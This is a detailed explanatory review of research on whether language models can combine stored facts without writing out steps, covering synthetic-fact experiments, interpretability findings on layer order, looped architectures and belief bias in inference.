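The difference between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 attempts each, but the fall to 20% is real. The last version differs from the one before only in describing Ulm instead of naming it, so requiring one more fact was enough to make the model fail most of the time.

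Guessing may explain some of the lower scores. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so only about seven elements are likely answers. Astra's 20% is not far above the roughly 14% that choosing among them at random would give, but guessing is much less likely to explain its 70% on the Danube version.

Some of the other prompts may have allowed shortcuts. In one, the model had to name a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew the national drink of a country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra always answered correctly, but "grain" and "brew" leave few candidates even for a model that ignores the flag. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps on some questions but thinks this unlikely for most. He describes the study as unsystematic, and 24 prompts by one writer cannot give a reliable accuracy rate for real facts in general.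 They do show a large difference between the two models, since Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

A larger test also showed a sharp improvement, though probably not in the use of stored knowledge. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra, without reasoning tokens, correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Lookup tasks usually supply the facts in the prompt, which makes a chain much easier to follow. Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly when the January 2026 tester gave it tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question.

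Astra's design may explain part of its improvement. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", running some layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited how far it uses this design. Subramani suspects that looping helps because each pass gives the network another chance to retrieve a stored fact. He is not satisfied with OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show whether looping is the cause, because the two models may differ in many other ways. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) study directly whether looping can fix ordinary networks' failure to combine stored facts.

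## What do experiments with invented facts show about combining knowledge?

Researchers invent facts, which they call synthetic, to make sure that a model's training data didn't already contain a question together with its answer. A search of public text can't prove this, because most developers don't publish their training data and a search for two names will miss a page that uses a nickname. No web page gives the birthplace of a made-up person's spouse, so a model that names the right city has either combined facts the researchers taught it or guessed.

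Using invented facts makes these experiments less realistic. During pre-training, a real fact may appear in hundreds of wordings, next to other facts about the same people and places. An invented fact usually appears in a short round of fine-tuning, in sentences built from a few templates. Researchers can instead train a small model from scratch only on invented people, but then the model itself is unrealistic. Success in such an experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can combine facts, but failure may only show that the model learned the facts in an unusual way.

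### Where was Russ's spouse born?

For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans invented 693 triplets, each naming a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. Hay, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity.

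The researchers fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on the two single facts from every triplet, each in 30 wordings. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the general skill of combining two facts. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the single facts in training and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

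All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, so they had done more than memorize sentences. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy can hide partial learning, because a model that moves the right city from hundredth to second in its ranking still scores zero. Balesni and colleagues therefore measured the probability that Llama and Qwen assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as the probability they assigned to a random city from the other test answers.

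The models had learned no falsehoods about these people and could recall every premise, so the independence baseline is close to 100%. True premises were not enough to produce true conclusions here because the models did not combine them.

One possible explanation is that the facts were stored in the wrong order. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so a model that identifies Hay in a late layer can't return to an earlier one to look up Hay's birthplace. But if the facts were stored in random order, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been near 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by training the marriages into Llama's early layers and the birthplaces into later ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the spouse in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for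 new ones.

### When invented facts do combine

The 2024 version of the paper was called *The Two-Hop Curse*. The revised version has a milder title and reports three conditions in which models did better than chance without writing out the steps.

The easiest way to get a model to combine facts was to put them in the prompt. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could often pick out the right pair of facts from a shuffled list that included ten irrelevant triplets. It only had to connect two sentences in the prompt, without recalling either from training.

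Models also did better than chance when the marriage and the birthplace appeared one after the other in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of combining, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can learn to link the two directly. Adding remarks about the couple's heights and climbing trips between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and accuracy fell to chance with ten, although the model still gave the right cities slightly more probability than random ones.

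The most convincing success came from pairing an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model could only know from pre-training that Martin Odersky created Scala, and no document could have linked him to her. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly, although this fine-tuning contained no two-hop questions.

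It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, which gives an independence baseline of roughly

$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 64\%.$$

The model therefore reached about a third of what its knowledge allowed. This average is rough because results varied widely between kinds of question, but it is well above chance, and memorised answers can't explain it. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and had no tested explanation for why one real fact makes such a difference.

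### A hundred thousand invented people

Perhaps 450 demonstrations were too few, or came too late, after pre-training had determined how the models store facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, published in June 2026, Yannis Karmim and colleagues tested a much larger number from the start of training. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy from the same set.

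They trained small models from scratch on biographies of all these people, with five differently worded versions of each. The variety matters because, in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained without it memorised its biographies almost perfectly but could answer virtually no questions about people left out of its question-and-answer training. Rewriting the biographies in several ways largely solved that problem.

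Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups of 50,000. They added text that combined two facts for the "exposed" group, but none for the "held-out" group. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so no held-out person appeared in the added text. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people.

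The team compared nine kinds of added text. Some used ordinary sentences, and others used a structured notation that lists a person, a relation and a value. Some named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." Others left the name out: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The main two-hop results for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, were:

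| Text added for exposed people | Exposed people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts only, in structured notation | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences naming the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences omitting the name | 54% | 1% |
| Structured notation naming the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% |
| Structured notation omitting the name | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and notation, with and without names | 76% | 1% |

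No kind of text helped with the held-out people. A model built like Llama 3 showed the same pattern, reaching at most 78% for exposed people and 2% for held-out ones.

Poor recall doesn't explain this. With no added text, the model answered 97% of one-hop questions about held-out people, which gives a baseline of about 94% for two-hop questions, but it answered only 1% of those. Recall of friends and enemies may be below this average, since picking out one person among 100,000 is harder than recalling a subject of study. In tests on exposed people, the same model named the right friend 86% of the time and the right birthday 92%. Even these figures give a baseline of 79% for a question about a friend's birthday. When Karmim and colleagues counted only cases where a model answered both one-hop questions correctly, the success rate for held-out people was still zero, so the compositionality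 gap was 100%.

Naming the bridge entity didn't help on its own because it removed the need to combine facts. In the training sentence, "Ashford" comes after "Delia Crane", whose biography gives her birthplace, so the model only practices recalling two single facts in turn, much as it would in a chain of thought. The test question doesn't mention Delia Crane, and only sentences that also leave out her name train the model to get from Marcus Halloway to Ashford without it. When the training data included such sentences, adding ones that named the bridge entity raised accuracy from 54% to 68%.

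The success with exposed people is harder to interpret. "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" states the answer to a two-hop question, so a model could memorise it as a single fact and ignore Delia Crane. The researchers kept the test people out of the fine-tuning questions, but not out of the added sentences. Some of the paper's figures suggest that memorisation played a part. In a breakdown by type of fact, the model trained on the mixture of text that gave 76% could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend or enemy first, it should have scored at most about 60%, apart from lucky guesses. This isn't conclusive, because the paper also gives an overall one-hop accuracy of 99% for the same mixture, which is impossible if two of the eight types of fact are at 60%.

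Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1–2% for everyone. A model that had learned a reusable way to get from one fact to the next should have managed it twice in a row at least occasionally. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text taught associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

### Longer chains need far more examples

Small models can learn to combine facts in new ways if they get enough training examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training data contained all the individual facts and a random sample of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. They then tested the model on other multi-hop questions whose answers were never stated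 in the training data, though the component facts had appeared in other combinations.

The model learned to answer two-hop, three-hop and even four-hop questions this way, with accuracy of 95% or more. But the number of example questions it needed grew about tenfold with each extra hop:

| Hops | Possible questions | Examples that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
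| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

These thresholds are approximate, because Yao and colleagues tried only a few amounts and never fewer than 20,000. But questions with more hops did need more examples. With half as many examples, the model scored only 5% on three-hop questions and 6% on four-hop ones. In a smaller world with 10 relations, three-hop questions needed 5 times as many examples as two-hop ones, and four-hop questions needed 20 times as many.

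The number of examples needed grows mainly because the number of ways to combine relations rises from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. To check this, Yao and colleagues kept four hops but allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions. The model then needed just 20,000 examples, so chain length by itself added little to the number needed.

The order of training also affected how many examples the model needed. When it learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, 100,000 four-hop examples were enough instead of two million. Mixing the easier questions in from the start did not have this effect.

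This result makes the failure with Russ and Hay easier to understand. In the world of 500 people, each fact that could come second in a two-hop question came second in about ten training examples on average. In the Russ and Hay experiment, each demonstrated birthplace came second for only one couple, so memorising the answer was just as easy as learning to combine the facts, which Balesni and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the failure.

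Yao and colleagues used models of at most 770 million parameters and questions built from templates. Real text involves far more than 20 relations, and no corpus could cover a large share of their combinations. Yet GPT-6 Astra can often link four or five real facts, so either large models need much less training on each combination or they get that training in some other form.

### Is exposure necessary?

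Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person without written steps only if its training text has already combined facts about that person. They argue that a larger model would not change this, because extra parameters can't supply a missing training signal. However, their largest model had 774 million parameters, and they tested it only without the added text. They also used short artificial texts instead of long natural documents, and only two relations between people.

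Llama 3 8B's answers about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen contradict the strictest version of this hypothesis. The model could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language, even though she, like a held-out person, had never appeared in text that combined facts about her.

Perhaps only the later fact in a chain needs to have been seen in that position during training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found this in small models trained on symbols. A fact the model had seen only by itself could eventually serve as the first hop of a new question, but it worked as the second hop only if the model had seen it as a second hop before. This fits Nadia's case, since text about programming may well have used the fact about Scala's creator as a second hop.

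It doesn't fit an experiment by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They taught OLMo 7B invented facts that had to come second, such as that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe. Then they asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The correct names rose in the model's ranking of possible answers, although no text had ever used these facts as a second hop. (A rise in rank is a more lenient test than giving the right answer.)

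The successes all involve a familiar bridge entity. Scala and Tokyo appear in many sentences, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject. Hay and Delia Crane are invented and appeared in only a few kinds of sentence during training. A model may need training on many uses of a bridge entity before it can connect two facts through it without writing it out. This would explain why one real fact helps so much, but these experiments did not vary the bridge entity's familiarity while keeping everything else the same.

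Other results suggest that combining facts depends on having seen each one in the right position. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained very small models on up to 250,000 invented people. The models could answer a new two-hop question only if its first fact had come first in another two-hop question and its second fact had come second in another. The amount of information the models could hold was also consistent with their storing each fact twice, once for each position. When the models wrote out the steps, they needed to learn each fact only once.

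Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, then showed that a model can get this exposure without any two-hop text about the held-out facts. They trained a small symbolic model and repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact to the position it would have as a second hop. The model then combined held-out facts with complete success, after scoring near zero without the placeholder. It still needed two-hop examples built from other facts, and those facts also had to appear with the placeholder. If this works for models trained on ordinary language, two-hop exposure is not strictly necessary, though some link between the held-out facts and practised ones would still be needed.

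### Does ordinary text supply the exposure?

Ordinary text often combines facts. A textbook might say that the straight-chain alkane with seven carbon atoms boils at 98 °C, without using the word "heptane". This sentence answers a two-hop question. If a model has already learned that this alkane is heptane and that heptane boils at 98 °C, training on the sentence can also teach it to combine the two facts.

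Feng and colleagues propose that models learn the skill from such sentences, provided they have already learned the facts. If a model hasn't yet learned that the alkane is heptane, it can only memorise the sentence as another fact. To test this, they continued the pre-training of several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented facts and their consequences. When all the consequences came before the facts, the models did not learn to draw consequences from further new facts. Real training text mixes facts and consequences, so a model should encounter many consequences after it has learned the facts behind them.

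Ordinary text may also teach more basic habits that artificial data leave out. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small models on single facts and added examples in which the model only had to repeat the bridge entity. These examples enabled the models to answer simple two-hop questions they had never seen, although accuracy fell as each subject took part in more combinations. Models trained on ordinary text already learn to repeat names. But Lin and colleagues doubt that their models reasoned in two steps, and think the models formed a direct link between subject and answer.

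None of these experiments measured how often a particular fact gets this kind of exposure in real text. Facts about capitals and film stars probably get it often, and facts about most private individuals rarely or never. If combining facts depends on this exposure, models should combine well-known facts much more successfully than obscure ones, even when they can recall both. The evidence from current models is mixed. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4 did better with better-known facts, but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

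## Why do stored facts fail to combine inside the network?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" in a single forward pass, a model has to identify the bridge entity, John Lennon, and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. A model that has stored both facts may still fail because it doesn't identify Lennon, identifies him too late, or represents him in a form that its later layers can't use.

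### Reading and replacing internal states

Researchers look for the point of failure by reading or changing the network's vectors. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for Stevie Wonder with the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to a vector from an earlier layer to get token probabilities. If "John" is among the most probable tokens, the vector contains information about Lennon.

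In patching, a researcher records a vector in one run, inserts it into another run at a chosen layer and position, and compares the outputs. Suppose the researcher replaces the vector at the end of "Imagine" with one from "Thriller", and the model then names a wife of Michael Jackson. This would show that the model uses that vector to identify the performer.

Patching is needed because the logit lens, like a probe, can reveal information that the network doesn't use. Ye and colleagues found that early in training, when their small network could answer almost no new two-hop questions, the logit lens already revealed the correct bridge entity 92% of the time.

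### The layer-order account

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used these tools on six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata and removed those a model could complete without the song or without the word "performer". They then compared questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

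Their main tool was Patchscopes, which reads a vector by patching it into a separate prompt. This prompt listed names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and the model then described whatever the vector represented. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 on average, at the end of the song title or other subject. The final answer appeared at about layer 13 or 14, at the last word of the original prompt.

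Because of this order, a model may find the bridge entity only after passing the layers that could use it, which is the failure Balesni and colleagues considered for Russ and Hay. To test this on real facts, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier one, so the layers in between could process it. This method, which they call back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position.

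A question counts as rescued in those figures if any choice of layers worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 possible pairs of layers, so some rescues may be luck. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two. Still, back-patching adds no new facts, so the rescues suggest that many failures come from when or where the network uses its knowledge.

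### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a network must find the bridge entity before it can find the answer, the answer should not be readable first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked this with Patchscopes on questions of up to four hops. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they found:

| Hops | First bridge entity appears (average layer) | Final answer appears (average layer) | Questions where the answer appears first |
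|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the network works through two-hop questions in the expected order, but for more than a third of them it does not. Liu and colleagues propose that the network recalls many possible answers from the wording of the question while it is still working through the chain, and that deeper layers select among them. For example, the words "the capital of" may lead the network to recall London and Paris before it has identified the country.

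The early answers may partly be an artefact of Patchscopes, which is noisy in early layers and can produce common names there, such as those of countries, by chance. When the team filtered out the least relevant outputs, the four-hop answers still appeared before the first bridge entity, but the difference shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, an older model, the four-hop answers appeared after the first bridge entity on average.

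An answer that appears early may also have little effect on the output. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the early-layer vectors at the end of the question had much less effect than disturbing those at its subject. In GPT-J, which is weaker, the end of the question mattered more. This would make sense if the outputs of weaker models depend more on early answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found no trace of a film's director when a model gave the director's birth year, also studied what determines the route a model takes. For each kind of question, they fitted a linear mapping from the subject's vector to the answer's vector. Where this mapping worked well, the bridge entity was usually hard to detect. In a small Llama 3 model, the quality of the mapping explained about 65% of this variation between kinds of question.

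A film's age gives a rough idea of when its director was born, so the direct route may sometimes be a guess from similar facts. The layer-order account describes only the other route, in which the model finds the bridge entity and uses it. A model needs this route when no pattern links the subject directly to the answer.

### Why the second lookup fails

Researchers have studied this route most closely in small networks trained from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer network on facts about 2,000 invented entities and on two-hop examples built from 95% of those facts. The network fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9% of new combinations correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This delayed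 improvement is called grokking.

However, even after 2 million steps, the network never learned to combine the other 5% of facts, which it had seen only on their own. Patching and the logit lens suggested that the lower layers found the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to find the answer. The upper layers would therefore need their own copy of any fact that came second, but they had apparently learned copies only of facts that came second in the training examples.

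The network did not have this problem when comparing two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were better at adding two recalled numbers than at using the sum to look up an element.

Zhang and colleagues investigated why the upper layers don't learn the missing facts. They trained a similar eight-layer network on 40,000 facts. The network saw 38,000 of these both by themselves and in two-hop examples; call these "practised" facts. It saw the other 2,000 only by themselves; call these "isolated" facts. They then tested it on new questions with every combination of the two, and later repeated the test with a looped network, which uses the same layers twice:

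| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

The standard network could use an isolated fact to find the bridge entity, but not to get from the bridge entity to the answer.

A patching test confirmed that the bridge entity was not the problem. In the earlier example, this would mean replacing the vector for Lennon formed from "the performer of 'Imagine'" with one formed from "the father of Julian Lennon". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", its upper layers treat the two vectors as the same person. Early in training, such swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps using vectors from practised facts were the first to preserve the answer, as accuracy on new combinations of practised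 facts rose. Swaps using vectors from isolated facts did so later, as the network learned to use isolated facts in the first position. Inserting random noise instead lowered accuracy, so the network depended on this vector.

The facts failed to combine because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up. When the network trains on "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono", its lower layers can already find Yoko Ono. The upper layers only have to pass that answer on, so they don't learn to look up Lennon's wife from an internal vector for him.

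Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first checked whether a single matrix $W$ could predict the final vector $h^{\text{final}}$ from the vector at layer 5:

$$h^{\text{final}} \approx W h^{5}.$$

This worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into output. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

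They also stopped the upper layers from reading earlier parts of the input. Cutting off access to the subject made little difference for single facts, but cutting off access to the bridge entity reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

### Two repairs

If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers to look up isolated facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave the top three layers extra training on these facts, presenting each entity and relation as an internal vector instead of a word. Accuracy improved substantially on two-hop questions whose second fact was isolated, even though the training included no two-hop examples with isolated facts. This result is strong evidence for the explanation, but the method requires an extra stage of training.

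Looping is simpler. The team gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the network ran through the same four layers twice. Any fact it could look up on the first pass was then also available on the second. Looping also made the internal vectors more like the inputs the layers normally receive. The similarity between the bridge entity's vectors at layers 1 and 5 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

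The looped network also did well on natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, with 79% accuracy when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were. Elsewhere, the paper reports that deeper looped networks did better, and that an eight-layer one reached about 60%, not 84%, when both facts were isolated.

### Does this explain why one real fact helps?

The behaviour of the upper layers may explain the main results with invented people. The fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language was isolated, but the model's upper layers had probably already learned to look up Scala's creator. For Russ and Hay, and for the held-out people among the 100,000, both facts were isolated, so the upper layers had not learned the second lookup.

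The internal vectors also suggest why a familiar bridge entity helps. Ye and colleagues found that an isolated first fact could be combined with a second only once it produced a vector for the bridge entity similar to those produced by facts the model had practised combining. Training data contains many sentences that lead to Scala but hardly any that lead to Hay, so a model may be less likely to produce a similar vector for Hay.

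But a familiar bridge entity is not always enough. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the isolated and practised facts involved the same entities, so the bridge entity was usually familiar, yet the standard network still failed when the second fact was isolated. The partial success with the invented mayor of Tokyo is therefore hard to explain, because that fact was also isolated and came second. Perhaps fine-tuning a large pre-trained model also changes its upper layers enough to give them some access to the new fact.

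### A bridge in the wrong form

Looping doesn't always solve the problem. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, set a harder test with two invented worlds of 500 entities each. The worlds shared relations but no entities. The network learned all the single facts from both worlds, but saw two-hop examples only from the first.

After one pass, a plain looped network could recall every fact. On two-hop questions, it also gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100%. But after the second pass, it correctly answered only 71% of new questions about the first world and 8% of those about the second.

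The second pass had learned to look up these facts from embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens when they enter the first layer. It often failed because the first pass left a vector for the bridge entity that pointed in quite a different direction from the correct embedding. In the second world, the similarity between the two was only 0.27.

Fu and colleagues tested this by blending the two vectors between passes, without any further training:

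$$h_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e.$$

Here $h$ is the vector the first pass produces, $e$ is the rescaled embedding of the entity that $h$ most strongly indicates, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the embedding to mix in. Accuracy on the second world rose from 8% to 26% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both worlds approached 100% with $\alpha$ at about 0.5. DiscoLoop is a network design that mixes in these embeddings automatically. Writing a step out has a similar effect, because "John Lennon" then enters the first layer as ordinary text.

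The number of two-hop examples per fact probably also matters. The plain looped network in this experiment had about two for each single fact in the first world, whereas the network of Zhang and colleagues had about seven for each practised fact. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers let a network combine isolated facts when it had about 13 examples per fact.

Kohli and colleagues found that looped networks could follow chains longer than any in their training data if they ran more passes when answering. But too many passes made the predictions worse, which the team calls overthinking.

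### Training on every word

Many of these experiments trained networks to predict only the answer, but language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They used the two-world task, but wrote the facts as simple sentences like these:

- Ann's mother is Beth.
- Ann's mother's birthplace is Cork.

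The second sentence never names Beth. After "Ann's mother's", a model trained to predict every word learns to predict "birthplace", although "Beth" would be the more useful intermediate result. Training the model to predict only the answer avoids this conflict.

Zhang and Chen designed a family of looped networks called Baton, which turn the bridge entity found on the first pass into an embedding and place it in a separate slot for the second pass to read. They identified three conditions that seem to support success:

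1. Both lookups use the same computation that answers single-fact questions.
2. The bridge entity reaches the second lookup as an embedding.
3. The network can't simply copy an answer it produced on the first pass.

When trained only on answers, two of the three Baton versions reached 98% to 100% accuracy on two-hop questions about the second world, then stayed at 96% or above. Passing on the bridge entity as an ordinary internal vector instead of an embedding reduced accuracy to about 2%, even though the network still identified the right entity almost every time. DiscoLoop itself never exceeded 1.2% in this setting, which Zhang and Chen attribute to its ability to copy first-pass answers.

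The two successful versions differed in accuracy when trained on every word. Baton-H, which finds the bridge entity in the same place where it must predict the next word, never exceeded about 1% accuracy. Baton-Q₀ finds the bridge entity in a separate stream that doesn't predict words. Its accuracy peaked at between 50% and 98% across runs, but ended between 14% and 86%.

To look for the cause of this decline, the team split the training signal into parts. Let $q$ be the network's predicted probabilities for the next word, and let $e_y$ be 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for every other word. Training adjusts the network's scores according to the difference between them:

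$$q - e_y = (q - p_{\text{ref}}) + (p_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{train}}) + (p_{\text{train}} - e_y).$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ gives how often each word followed the same context in the training data, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives the frequencies expected if the data treated every entity alike. The last term is noise from which sentence happens to come up. The middle term rewards the network for memorising quirks of the data, such as which questions the training set happens to contain about Ann's mother. By changing what the network had to predict at words that the context doesn't determine, the team removed first the noise and then the quirks as well:

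| What Baton-Q₀ learns to predict besides the answer | Average peak accuracy | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Word frequencies in the training data | 93% | 73% |
| Frequencies that treat all entities alike | 93% | 58% |
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |

Removing the noise helped, but neither change prevented the decline. In the version with frequencies that treat all entities alike, accuracy stayed at 99% or above when training skipped every word of the two-hop sentences except the answer. Learning to predict the other words in those sentences therefore seems to weaken the network's ability to combine facts.

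The second lookup had deteriorated, but Zhang and Chen don't know how. The networks still recalled every fact about the second world at the end of training, so forgetting does not explain the decline. Nearly all the runs also still found the correct bridge entity for at least 86% of questions, and inserting the correct entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

### What this implies for ordinary pre-training

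Ordinary pre-training also teaches a model to predict every word, including those in sentences that combine facts. Near-perfect results from networks trained only on answers are therefore weak evidence of what the same designs would learn from ordinary text.

However, the decline may not occur in large models. The Baton networks have only about 3.4 million parameters and were trained on the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times. Large models are trained on far more varied text, usually with much less repetition. Zhang and Chen leave open whether their result applies to language models.

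GPT-6 Astra's success with chains of four or five facts shows that these failures are not inevitable in large models, whether or not its looped layers are the reason. Fu and colleagues also tried DiscoLoop in ordinary pre-training, where it achieved lower training loss and better benchmark scores than other looped networks, but general benchmarks don't show whether a model can combine facts it has only seen separately. A test of single facts wouldn't reveal a decline like Baton's either, because those networks still answered every single-fact question about the second world correctly.

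## Does writing out the steps lead models from true premises to true conclusions?

A model that answers a two-hop question in one forward pass has to find the bridge entity early enough, and in a form its later layers can use. Writing out the steps removes both difficulties. One example is the question of which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death.

To answer with its first token, a model has to recall from Tesla's name that he died at 86, carry that number forward as an internal vector, and use the vector to look up radon.

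With a chain of thought, the model first writes "Tesla died at 86", which takes one lookup. When it runs again to produce the next token, "86" enters the first layer as part of the input, just as it would if someone had asked for element 86. Finding radon then takes only one more lookup, so the model doesn't have to combine the two facts in a single forward pass. This is why GPT-4o answered over 90% of the SOCRATES questions correctly with written steps, but under 10% when it answered directly.

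A mistake in one written step can also lead to a false conclusion in the next. If a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and it wrongly writes that he died at 87, it then answers francium. It has recalled element 87 correctly and the step is valid, but the conclusion is false because the age was wrong. A chain of thought makes it much easier to combine facts, but the model still has to start from true premises, conclude only what follows from them, and notice its own mistakes.

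### When the conclusion is already familiar

Researchers test whether a model's conclusion follows from its premises by putting the premises in the prompt and asking the model whether they support a given statement. McKenna, Li and colleagues did this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), using pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", where the first supports the second. They then replaced the premise with a random one, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer supports the conclusion even though the conclusion is still true.

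They also asked each model separately whether it thought the conclusion was true. With random premises, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B wrongly accepted the inference about twice as often when they already believed the conclusion. (Nearly 10% of the random premises turned out to support the conclusion after all, so not every acceptance was a mistake.)

The models also did better on valid inferences when the statements were familiar. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", whatever the exporter or product. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in such sentences with other well-known ones, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92% to 55%. With obscure names it fell less, to 67%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

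This matters when someone asks what a particular document implies. A model that reads a company's rulebook may give an answer based on other rulebooks in its training data, which may be true of most companies but not this one.

These models are old, and they answered by choosing a letter without reasoning about the question. Later tests also use clearer standards of correctness. Many older datasets count an inference as correct if people generally accept it, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that a model could do well on them by copying common human fallacies. Syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, avoid this problem because their validity is determined by the rules of logic.

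Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. In some, logic and belief conflict. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. A model with belief bias, which judges an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, will get both wrong. Some of the results were:

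| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 54% |

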